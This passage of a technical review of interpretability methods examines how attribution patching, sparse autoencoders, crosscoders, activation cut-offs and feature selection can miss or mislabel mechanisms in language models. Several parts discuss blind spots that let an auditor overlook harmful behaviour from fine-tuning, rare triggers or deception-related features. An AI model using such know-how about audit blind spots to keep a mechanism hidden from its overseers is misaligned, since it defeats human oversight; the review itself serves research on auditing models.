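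AtP* still missed a small minority of the important parts. GradDrop also helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends heavily on the prompt. But scores that are wrongly low are hard to catch, because researchers who patch the top-ranked parts to check for inflated scores have no reason to test the low-ranked ones. Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical bound on what their method misses.

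AtP* still approximates patching one part at a time, so even a perfect version would give both inputs of an OR gate a score of zero. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, the best score computed from the intact model was a version of AtP* with GradDrop, which found back-ups 67% of the time.

### Newer estimates

Newer methods change how the gradient passes through the network. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) holds certain factors constant during the backward pass, such as the scaling in normalisation layers, and needs the same compute as attribution patching. On indirect object identification, the correlation with true patching for MLP outputs rose from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 Large, but only from 0.47 to 0.62 in Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested. They used no special rule for attention, so the method doesn't address softmax saturation directly.

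Edin and colleagues address this with GIM, a method that recalculates the softmax on the backward pass with more even weights, which approximates ablating several attention scores together. On a standard benchmark, GIM's circuits had an average performance score of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP tested on all the tasks and 0.93 for basic EAP. Circuits score higher on this measure when they do the task well, so leaving out parts that oppose the answer can raise the score. GIM and the improved EAP scored about the same on a second measure, which tests how closely circuits match the full model. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM assumes any change affects all the interacting attention scores, which is not always true.

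Neither paper compares its method with AtP*, so the results demonstrate an improvement over plain attribution patching but do not show which method misses the least.

Attribution graphs avoid some of these problems. Two active features that duplicate each other are each scored on their own contribution, and the influence calculation uses absolute values, so +1.00 and −0.90 don't cancel. But the graph still omits a back-up feature that is inactive on the prompt.

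### Testing in both directions

Chen, Yang and colleagues address this problem by combining noising and denoising. In their version, ACDC runs both tests on each connection and removes it only if the two changes together stay below the threshold. EAP adds the scores from two gradients, and EdgePruning learns one set of connections in each direction and averages the results. This roughly doubles the computation, whereas testing every pair of GPT-2's 32,000 connections would take about 512 million tests.

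For ACDC and EdgePruning, circuits found by combining noising and denoising were about as faithful as circuits from noising alone, and Chen, Yang and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical. That seems too modest for anyone who wants to know what a circuit leaves out, because the combined circuits are more complete. Denoising alone is not a substitute for combining the two. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies RelP in the denoising direction, which should help with OR gates but could miss inputs to AND gates.

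Using noising and denoising together can still miss parts, because the analysis of the gates assumes that each one feeds directly into the output, and real circuits contain gates that feed into other gates. Suppose a model gives an answer if B is on and at least one of A1 and A2 is on. With noising, removing A1 changes nothing, because A2 is still on. With denoising, restoring A1 changes nothing, because B is still off. The same is true of A2, so both score zero in both directions. A method that scores each part separately would remove them both, while ACDC would keep one. To find A1, a researcher would have to test it with A2 removed and B in place. Gong and colleagues' method does this, but only once the researcher knows that A2 matters.

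## Sparsity penalties and what the dictionary leaves out

Pruning, searching and scoring all start from a list of parts. When those parts are features, dictionary training has already determined what is on the list.

### How a penalty becomes a cut-off

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) describes the standard sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, as λ times the sum of all feature activations.

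Take a single feature, and suppose that the model's true activation has size x in that feature's direction. Training pushes the feature's own activation, f, towards the value that minimises

(x − f)² + λf, where f cannot be negative.

The slope of this expression is 2(f − x) + λ, which is zero at f = x − λ/2. If x is below λ/2, that value would be negative, and the expression rises all the way from f = 0, so zero is the best choice. The result is a rule called soft thresholding:

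f = x − λ/2 if x is above λ/2, and f = 0 otherwise

With λ = 0.4, the cut-off is 0.2. A signal of size 1 gets an activation of 0.8, a signal of size 0.25 gets 0.05, and a signal of size 0.15 gets an activation of 0. The penalty therefore reduces the activation of every signal it keeps, which researchers call shrinkage, and removes the rest.

If several features point at right angles to each other, the squared error splits into one term per feature, and the rule applies to each of them separately. Now take a signal with energy E (its squared length) and spread it equally over n such directions. Each direction has size √(E/n), which is below the cut-off λ/2 once n exceeds 4E/λ². From that point on, the whole signal disappears. With E = 1 and λ = 0.4, the limit is 25 directions:

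| Directions | Size of each | Activation of each | Energy of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 16% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 64% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 | 100% |

The signal is equally strong in all five rows. The fixed cut-off in the earlier worked example removed mechanism B for the same reason, but a researcher could lower that cut-off and look again, whereas here they would have to train a new dictionary. Halving λ would raise the limit to 100 directions, but it would also make many more features active.

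Instead of an L1 penalty, Ameisen and colleagues used one that rises steeply for weak activations and levels off for strong ones, which removes most of the shrinkage. In the extreme case, the penalty is a fixed λ for each active feature, whatever its strength. Dropping a signal of strength x then adds x² to the loss and keeping it adds λ, so the loss is lowest when the signal is kept at full strength if x² is above λ and dropped otherwise. A signal spread over n directions disappears once n exceeds E/λ. With E = 1 and λ = 0.04, the limit is again 25. A signal spread over fewer directions now survives intact, but one spread over more still disappears completely.

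### When a spread-out signal gets its own feature

The derivation treats the directions as given, whereas a real dictionary learns them. If the 100 parts in the last row of the table always occur together in the same proportions, they add up to a single vector of length 1. A dictionary can learn one feature for that vector, with an activation of 0.8 and an error of 4%. A signal spread over many neurons can therefore be visible in a dictionary, which is the main reason for training one.

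The signal has to recur often enough to get a feature, though, because the dictionary has a limited number of features. Under the L1 loss, a feature for a signal of size x lowers the loss by (x − λ/2)² each time the signal occurs. With λ = 0.4, a signal of size 1 that occurs on one token in 10,000 lowers the average loss by 0.000064. A signal of size 0.3 that occurs on one token in 100 lowers it by 0.0001. If there is room for only one feature, using it for the weaker signal gives the lower loss, so rare concepts tend to be missing.

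A signal also needs a stable direction for the dictionary to represent it as one feature. The curved line-length counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku has none, so the dictionary split it into ten features. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a more severe version of this problem in synthetic data, where dictionaries that allow only a fixed number of active features per input had high reconstruction error on concepts with more dimensions than that number.

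Hindupur and colleagues argue more broadly that every sparse autoencoder design assumes a certain geometry and filters for concepts that fit it. In the most common designs, for example, each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot cleanly pick out a concept with a curved boundary, such as one that depends on an activation's distance from the centre. They built an alternative that compares activations with learned reference points and lets the number of active features vary. It did better on their synthetic data and on two small real models. They do not expect any single design to suit every purpose, so training a second dictionary of a different design could be a useful check on the first.

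### Features that look specific to one model

A sparsity penalty can also make a tool show a difference that does not exist. Researchers use crosscoders to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. An auditor could use this comparison to look for harmful behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined the method on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

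In such a crosscoder, each feature has one activation, f, but two directions, one for each model. If b and c are the lengths of its directions in the base model and the chat model, the L1 penalty for the feature is

λ · f · (b + c)

A feature with b = 0 contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the base model. Earlier work took such features to be concepts that the model acquired in fine-tuning. It placed each feature on a scale from 0 (base model only) to 1 (chat model only):

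score = ½ · (1 + (c − b) / max(b, c))

Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9 and "shared" if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. They identified two ways a concept present in both models can be classified as chat-only.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces the weaker of a concept's two versions to zero. Suppose a concept has size 0.24 in the chat model and 0.20 in the base model, and λ is 0.4. Its true score is 0.58, so it is shared. Soft thresholding subtracts λ/2, or 0.2, from each model's size separately. This leaves 0.04 and 0, which gives a score of 1. The base model's version becomes part of the reconstruction error.

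The second, latent decoupling, can happen even if the concept is equally strong in both models. One shared feature of size 1 has a sparsity penalty of λ · (1 + 1), or 2λ. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always fire together have the same total penalty, λ + λ, and reconstruct both models just as well, so the loss doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

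To measure how common these problems are, they calculated how well each chat-only feature explains the base model's activations compared with the chat model's. They did this separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction, where decoupled concepts appear, and for its error, where shrunken ones appear. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features were not specific to the chat model.

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text. Without the penalty, training doesn't push weak directions to zero. Duplicating a concept also uses two of the limited number of active features, where a shared feature would use one. With the same average number of active features, this crosscoder had fewer features that looked chat-only, but most of them truly were.

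The researchers also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added sets of features to the base model's activations, fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far this closed the gap to the chat model's normal predictions. For the first nine tokens they measured in each response, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap and the lower-scoring half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by a measure of their own instead, the top half did almost as well as the BatchTopK features. The L1 crosscoder had learned many features that affect behaviour, but the score did not identify them.

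BatchTopK mainly corrected the labels and did not capture more of the difference between the models. With all their features, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over full responses. Adding the chat model's reconstruction error instead closed slightly more. The features did much better at the start of a response, where they closed 78% of the gap and the error closed less than half as much. A crosscoder may therefore show fairly well how fine-tuning changes the opening of an answer, such as a refusal, but miss much of what changes later.

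Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of small models, though they saw similar artefacts in several others. A shared feature that looks new is a false alarm that wastes an auditor's time, but a test like theirs can detect it. The changes that remain in the reconstruction error are a bigger concern because no feature represents them.

### What is in the reconstruction error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) began the detailed study of this error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They tried to predict each error from the activation being reconstructed, using sparse autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used only linear regression, fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000.

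The regression predicted about half of the error vector from the activations, and more than 90% of its norm, or length. Across dictionaries, the figures ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the norm. Random noise could not be predicted this way, so the error is largely systematic, and an activation contains enough information to estimate how badly the dictionary will reconstruct it.

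Soft thresholding suggests one reason for the predictable half of the error. If a dictionary ignores a direction completely, the error in that direction is the original signal, which is a linear function of the activation. Engels and colleagues similarly conclude that the dictionary mostly fails to learn some large linear subspaces. They also considered whether the regression had only picked up shrinkage. If it had, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

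They call the other half nonlinear error. A new dictionary trained on this half left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its features were somewhat less interpretable. They infer that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a better dictionary could discover. But it is no less important to the model, because adding either half back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that half.

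The dictionaries used for attribution graphs also leave substantial errors. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also trained a dictionary with 10 million features on a small 18-layer model, and its error was 11.5% with 88 active features per token. These are averages, and the error on a single prompt can be much larger, as with the disguised request for password-stealing software. The graph for that prompt contained refusal features where the assistant's answer begins, but the path traced back from them ended in error nodes on the scrambled words.

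### Low error with the wrong features

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a dictionary has found the features the model uses. In real models the true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and about 20 active features. The researchers trained four sparse autoencoder designs, each with the correct number of features and the correct average number active.

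In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The frequencies the researchers chose imply that the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity. A dictionary can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the features.

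Uneven frequencies only partly explain the poor recovery. When all features were equally common, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200, while TopK found 99.9%. But TopK had no such advantage on real activations, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the artificial set-up, which also leaves out the correlations between real features. The 7–9% recovery rate is good evidence that a dictionary can have low error and still miss most features, but it is not an estimate of how many features a dictionary finds in a real language model.

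For real models, they compared normal dictionaries with ones whose training was restricted. In one version, training could move each feature's direction only slightly from a random starting point, to a cosine similarity of no less than 0.8. On Gemma 2 2B, these dictionaries explained about 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal ones. A language model described their features almost as accurately as those of normal dictionaries. They also did as well as normal dictionaries in a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

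This handicap still leaves some room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a direction learned during training, which may be enough to capture something real. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which lets only about 10% change, the explained variance fell to 69%, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. The standard scores are evidently poor measures of whether a dictionary has learned the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the scores, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They did not test transcoders or crosscoders.

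Reconstruction cannot settle which directions a dictionary should use. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) points out that a linear dictionary with perpendicular directions reconstructs every input equally well after any rotation of those directions within the space they span. For example, if a signal of size 1 lies entirely along one of two features, rotating the features by 45 degrees splits the signal between them, with a size of 0.71 in each, and leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

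The best argument for a sparsity penalty is that training would not favour readable features without it. The L1 penalty is λ for the original features and 1.41λ for the rotated ones, so it favours the version in which one feature contains the whole signal. But it can also favour merging distinct features. If the model has two features of size 1 that always occur together, the penalty is 2λ if the dictionary keeps them separate and only 1.41λ if it merges them, so the dictionary shows one concept where the model has two.

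### Do larger dictionaries solve the problem?

The usual answer to these concerns is to train larger dictionaries, which helps to some extent. In Ameisen and colleagues' experiments, larger dictionaries had lower error and more interpretable features, and the graphs' completeness scores also improved, with "large but diminishing returns". Larger dictionaries also have more room for signals that recur only occasionally.

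Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries mostly have high error on the same passages as smaller ones. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude of dictionary size, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. Applying a better method for choosing the activations to already trained dictionaries lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

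Allowing more active features helped more. This fits the derivation, in which widening the dictionary adds directions but leaves the cut-off at λ/2, while weakening the penalty lowers the cut-off. But each additional active feature adds a node to the graph. If analysts follow the joint review's advice and train with five to ten times as many active features as they want to keep, pruning removes 80–90% of them, so part of the loss moves from the dictionary to pruning. This is still an improvement, because analysts can change a pruning threshold in seconds, but it does not make a diffuse mechanism easier to read.

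Larger dictionaries also tend to split concepts into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew. A method that averages scores over many prompts would score each of these narrow features lower than a single general one, so splitting can make pruning more likely to remove a mechanism.

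Lowering the error may not bring the dictionary closer to the model's own mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the model and in the version built from features, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over subsequent layers and were, if anything, slightly worse for larger dictionaries. The researchers warn that even a dictionary with no error on its training text could have learned a different calculation from the model's, and that the difference would show only on unusual inputs.

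Two 2026 papers suggest that reconstruction error is a poor guide to how well a dictionary accounts for a model's behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports on six autoencoders trained at the same place in Gemma-3 1B. Across three behaviours, the reconstruction error on a prompt had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.03) with two measures of how poorly the features accounted for the model's behaviour when several of them changed together. *ReSAE* (2026) describes dictionaries designed to represent what a layer does rather than what it passes on. They reconstruct less of the activation than ordinary dictionaries, but the model's predictions degrade less when their reconstructions replace the activations. Reconstruction error is still worth reporting because a high value is a clear warning, but an auditor should not choose between two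 dictionaries on that basis alone.

### What error nodes reveal

A better defence is that attribution graphs show the error as error nodes, so the reader can see where the explanation stops. This is an advantage over a tool that silently discards whatever it cannot represent. In the case of the disguised malware request, readers could see from the error nodes that the graph did not explain the refusal.

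That case was unusually clear, whereas most graphs contain some error everywhere. If the normal error is 21.7%, and the dictionary completely misses a mechanism that makes up 1% of the activation's energy, the error rises to no more than 22.7%, which an auditor would have little reason to notice. A mechanism with a small share of the energy can still have a large effect on the answer. The influence calculation can show that an error node matters to the output, but the node combines everything the dictionary missed at one place into a single vector, which might contain many harmless details or one harmful computation.

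*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* shows that a dictionary can leave out some of the evidence that a particular document was part of a model's fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, and trained detectors on both. In the Pythia models, detection was weaker from the reconstruction, and detectors recovered much of the lost signal from the error. The error was also the better source in all ten combinations of model and autoencoder they tested, across six model families. Document length, word choice and activation size did not explain the result.

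This matters for safety because some methods try to suppress unwanted behaviour by changing features, which leaves the error untouched. However, a detector that can read something from the error shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. Minder and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that the model uses it, since adding the error changed what the model predicted.

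Error nodes also don't show mistakes that leave the reconstruction intact. If a dictionary merges two concepts, splits one between two models, or reconstructs an activation from the wrong features, the error can be low and the graph will look complete. The defence therefore holds for signals the dictionary dropped, but not for those it misrepresented.

An auditor can look for the dropped signals by studying the error directly, as researchers did with the memorisation detectors. But training those detectors required documents known to be inside or outside the fine-tuning data, and an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour usually has no such labelled examples.

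## Activation thresholds and the choice of which features to look at

After a dictionary is trained, a cut-off rule determines which features count as active on each token, and the researcher then chooses some of the active ones to study.

### Three cut-off rules

For each token, the dictionary's encoder gives every feature a score. Most current dictionaries set all but a few of these scores to zero in one of three ways:

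- JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each feature, learned in training. A score above the threshold stays as it is, and any other score becomes zero.
- TopK keeps the k highest scores on each token, whatever their size.
- BatchTopK keeps the n × k highest scores in a batch of n tokens, so one token can have more than k active features and another fewer.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the third rule because TopK allows the same number of features for every token, however much information the token carries. In one of their dictionaries, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. After training, they use one fixed threshold for all features, so that the features active on a token don't depend on the other text in the batch. They estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest surviving score over many batches.

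JumpReLU is common in dictionaries for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues used it for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as the activation function in Gemma Scope 2, a public set of dictionaries for Gemma 3 models.

A threshold's size means little outside its own dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports much higher thresholds with BatchTopK than with JumpReLU. As the average number of active features grew, the BatchTopK threshold fell, as expected, but the JumpReLU thresholds rose, perhaps offsetting a change elsewhere in the encoder.

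### A token with 60 weak concepts

Suppose a token carries 60 concepts, each with its own feature and a score of about 0.2. TopK with k = 32 drops 28 of them, and tiny differences in score determine which ones. If the features are orthogonal, the dropped ones contain about 47% of the signal's energy.

Under BatchTopK, a batch of four tokens would share 4 × 32 = 128 places, so the number left for this token's 60 weak concepts depends on the other three tokens. If each of those has 20 strong concepts, they take 60 places, and all 60 weak concepts fit into the remaining 68. If each has 40, they take 120 places and leave eight.

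| Rule | Condition | Weak concepts kept |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | k = 32 | 32 |
| BatchTopK in training | 20 strong concepts on each other token | 60 |
| BatchTopK in training | 40 strong concepts on each other token | 8 |
| BatchTopK after training | threshold of 0.15 | 60 |
| BatchTopK after training | threshold of 0.25 | 0 |

Real batches are much larger (4,096 activations in Bussmann and colleagues' experiments), so three neighbours would not matter this much, but weak concepts still compete with strong ones elsewhere in the batch. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "activation lottery", in which rare, strong features can crowd out weaker but more informative ones. BatchTopK keeps more features than TopK for a token with many strong concepts, but it can keep fewer for a token whose concepts are all weak.

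JumpReLU applies each feature's threshold regardless of the other features' scores, so features don't compete with one another. It still sets a score of 0.2 to zero if that feature's threshold is 0.25.

The 28 features that TopK drops could together matter to the model's answer. If they all push the same output in the same direction, their combined push is 28 × 0.2 = 5.6, more than five times that of a single feature with a score of 1 and an equally strong connection to the output.

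### Features close to the cut-off

A feature that barely passes the cut-off may become inactive when someone rewords the prompt. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features active on a text stayed active on paraphrases of it. In a TopK dictionary for GPT-2, 94.1% of the features closest to the cut-off became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

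Rare features (those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time) were the least reliable. On average, they stayed active in about 65% of cases with k = 32 but only 50% with k = 128, although the dictionary reconstructed the activations better with the larger k. Dictionary size made almost no difference. Scores lie closer together further down the ranking, so a larger k puts the cut-off where small changes can reorder the features. The gap between the last feature kept and the first one rejected was below 0.01 in 10% of cases with k = 32 and in 54% with k = 128.

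Allowing more active features therefore recovers more of the signal, but the additional features do not appear every time. Some of the dropouts may be correct, because a feature can represent a particular wording that the paraphrase changes. Huang and colleagues also excluded features active less than 0.5% of the time from these averages, because they had too little data on them. A feature for a rare trigger would probably be excluded.

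Running several versions of a prompt takes little extra work and reduces the chance of missing a feature. If a feature has an independent 50% chance of appearing on each version, it will appear on at least one of five versions about 97% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the same feature may fail to appear on similar wordings.

A score of zero also hides how far a feature was from being active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines features that switch off when a prompt becomes more specific, and separates those whose score before thresholding was near zero from those whose score was strongly negative. The dictionary outputs zero in both cases, but a near-zero score means the feature only weakly matches the input, while a strongly negative one may be a sign that something suppressed the feature.

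### Why researchers drop weak activations on purpose

Many researchers regard weak activations as mostly noise. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) recommends a minimum threshold when evaluating features, on the grounds that a small activation usually means the feature has not detected anything. Ameisen and colleagues note that features often activate weakly on several unrelated things, so they gave stronger activations more weight when estimating the connections between features across many prompts.

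Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested how much harder weak activations are to interpret. They showed a reader five short passages, four that activated a feature to a similar degree and one that did not activate it, and asked which was the odd one out. Human readers were right 65% of the time overall and 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. When language models did the test, accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest tenth of activations than for the weakest, but accuracy on the weakest was still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% at every activation strength.

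Weak activations are therefore harder to interpret but still carry some usable information, which a high threshold discards. The test covered only activations kept by a TopK rule with k = 32 in a small model, so it provides no evidence about signals below that cut-off.

An activation's readability does not determine its effect on the output. In an attribution graph, a weak activation with a strong connection can contribute more than a strong activation with a weak connection. A direct test would set only each feature's weak activations to zero and measure the change in the model's predictions, but none of these studies did that. The best indirect evidence is the effect of the reconstruction error on the model's predictions, but that error includes everything the dictionary missed, not just the signals below the cut-off.

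### Features that are almost always on

Researchers also tend to distrust features that fire very often. Dictionaries are supposed to find concepts that occur rarely, and a feature that fires on a third of all tokens is hard to label from examples. Some researchers have added penalties to remove such features.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many frequently active features reflect something in the model and are not just a by-product of training the dictionary. They studied features active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They deleted the directions of these features from the model's activations and trained a new dictionary on the result. The new dictionary had far fewer frequent features. Deleting the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect.

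Some of the features had recognisable roles, such as tracking the distance from the start of a sentence or favouring next words that begin with a certain letter. Others did not respond to any readable pattern of tokens, but removing them changed how uncertain the model's predictions were, in some cases much more than removing random features did. A researcher who kept only features with clear labels would miss this mechanism, even though it is active much of the time.

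Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequent features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. When they searched for features that track position, they ignored the JumpReLU threshold and measured how far the activations extended in each feature's direction, because they expected the direction to carry information even when the feature counted as off.

### Labels based on the strongest examples

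A label based mostly on a feature's strongest examples can be too narrow. Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 passages, most strongly on 500 about baseball and more weakly on 9,500 about other team sports. The ten strongest are all about baseball, so the researcher labels the feature "baseball", although 95% of the passages are about other sports.

Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in 2021 as an "interpretability illusion". They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model, and found that a neuron could appear to represent one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. Each set of top sentences was coherent, so a reader who saw only one set could not tell that the pattern would fail elsewhere.

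Sampling passages across the whole range of activation strengths reduces this problem. *DECODE* (2026), for example, divides a feature's activations into four levels of strength and takes five passages from each. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still follows the older practice and bases its explanations on the ten sentences with the highest activation.

Ameisen and colleagues first read a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as "sums ending in 5" because of what came next in the text. Every such sum ends in 5, so both labels fit every passage about addition on which the feature fires, strongly or weakly, and better sampling of those passages would not have prevented the mistake. The labels differ only on sums such as 21 + 34, which end in 5 but do not activate the feature. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of final digits give a sum ending in 5, and the feature covers at most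 two of them.

Under the correct label, the feature is also an intermediate step that looks up the result for one pair of digits. A feature for sums ending in 5 would instead represent part of the answer. The researchers expect worse problems with features for the many shades of refusal, where no complete list of inputs exists.

A more widely applicable check is to write new text that fits the label and see whether the feature fires. For "sums ending in 5", at least eight of the ten digit pairs would fail to activate the feature, which would expose the error. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Texts based on that label did not activate it, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features that did not fire on any of the text generated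 for them, although their labels had scored over 0.9 in a standard test of interpretability. For three of these, the cause may have been the way the generated passages began.

An auditor who searches labels for words like "deception" could miss a relevant feature if its strongest examples are about something harmless, such as characters in novels.

### Tracing 30 features or all of them

Researchers who trace features one at a time often start with those that have clear labels. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, examined the effect of this choice in Geneformer, a transformer trained on data about which genes are active in individual cells. Kendiukhov had earlier traced 30 features per layer, chosen from those that best matched known biology. In the new study, he or she traced all 4,065 features in layer 5 that fired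 often enough.

Kendiukhov ablated each feature and recorded which features in later layers changed. He found 1,393,850 connections, compared with 52,116 in the earlier study. Of the 20 features with the most connections, eight had no annotation, meaning the genes most associated with them did not match any known process in three biological databases.

The new study found 27 times as many connections as the earlier one but traced 135 times as many features, so the average number of connections per feature fell from 1,737 to 343. Differences in the set-up explain much of this fall. The earlier study measured effects in 12 later layers and 200 cells, while the new one measured them in three layers and 20 cells. The averages per measured layer were 145 and 114.

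Eight of the top 20 features had no annotation, close to the nine expected by chance, since about 46% of all the features were unannotated. Annotated and unannotated features are therefore about equally likely to be well connected, but choosing features by annotation would still have excluded 40% of the top 20. The small sample was a bigger limitation, since 30 features picked at random from 4,065 would usually include none of the top 20.

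Even the "exhaustive" study excluded features that fired less than 0.1% of the time, which removed 543 of the dictionary's 4,608 features. It also kept a connection only if the effect was consistent and larger than half a standard deviation, so a feature with many small effects would appear to have few connections. All the cells came from a single cell line, so features for other cell types may have had little chance to fire.

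### What the joint ablations show

Kendiukhov also ablated related features together and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects:

R = |effect of removing A, B and C| / (|effect of A| + |effect of B| + |effect of C|)

The average was 0.59 for triplets from the same biological process, compared with a median of 0.74 for pairs in the earlier study. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is highly redundant and that the redundancy is greater in larger groups.

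Back-up parts would produce the opposite result, however. In an OR gate, the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, but only seven of 5,000 measurements showed this pattern. A joint effect smaller than that sum (a ratio below 1) fits an AND gate, but it also fits a chain. Each triplet contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so an early feature may have acted through a later one. In a chain of three features with equal effects, the ratio is one third, even though each feature is necessary.

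The drop from 0.74 to 0.59 is also weak evidence that redundancy grows with group size. If equal effects overlap completely, the ratio is one half for pairs and one third for triplets, so it can fall without any change in the kind of overlap. The experiment shows that effects measured one at a time can overstate a group's combined effect. It provides almost no evidence of hidden back-ups, and it covers only eight triplets, which Kendiukhov again chose by annotation.

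### Choosing features in language models

The Geneformer study gives language model researchers a reason not to assume that the features they understand best are the most important. It cannot show how often studies of language models miss something by making this assumption. "Unannotated" also means something different for language models, because automated pipelines can write a description, accurate or not, for almost any feature. Attribution graphs rank features by influence before anyone reads a label, so a preference for clear labels matters later, when researchers choose which nodes to put in a diagram.

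Sampling features at random avoids favouring those with clear labels, but *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that it may underrepresent the few features that contribute most to a model's behaviour. A dictionary could therefore score well on average even if its most influential features remain unexplained.

An alternative is to ablate every feature and study those with the largest effects, but this can select artefacts, as Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained several TopK dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. On average, 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects in one dictionary had no close match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

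The cause is a single direction that accounts for most of the activation variance in many models. A dictionary can represent it with one feature, or with several that each point partly along it and partly perpendicular to it. For example, the features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) add up to (1.2, 0), so their perpendicular parts cancel. Ablating one leaves the other's perpendicular part uncancelled. This disturbs the model and makes the ablated feature look important. In four models, removing only the perpendicular part of the top features reproduced 88–100% of the damage. Each training run finds a different combination of such features.

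The problem depends on both the model and the cut-off rule. In two Gemma models, where the main direction is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred. In GPT-2, the share was 5.5% with TopK, 11.5% with JumpReLU and 17.5% with BatchTopK, but 100% with an L1 penalty. The L1 penalty is lower for one feature pointing straight along the main direction than for several pointing partly sideways. Delisle and Tan address the problem by removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

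Kendiukhov's dictionaries for Geneformer also use TopK, and the study does not check whether its most connected features recur in a second dictionary. Some of these features, including those with no annotation, could be artefacts of this kind.

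## Testing what was thrown away

Every selection rule leaves a remainder, and researchers can test that remainder by experiment. Which mechanisms a test can reveal depends on what it removes. Take mechanism A from the earlier example as the circuit, with 17 parts worth 0.05 each, or 0.85 in all, and suppose that pruning discarded one other mechanism:

| Discarded mechanism | Loss from running only the circuit | Effect left after removing the circuit | Largest loss from removing one discarded part |
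|---|---|---|---|
| One part worth 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B: 150 parts worth 0.001 each | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| A dormant back-up for A | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| A mechanism whose trigger never appears | 0 | 0 | 0 |

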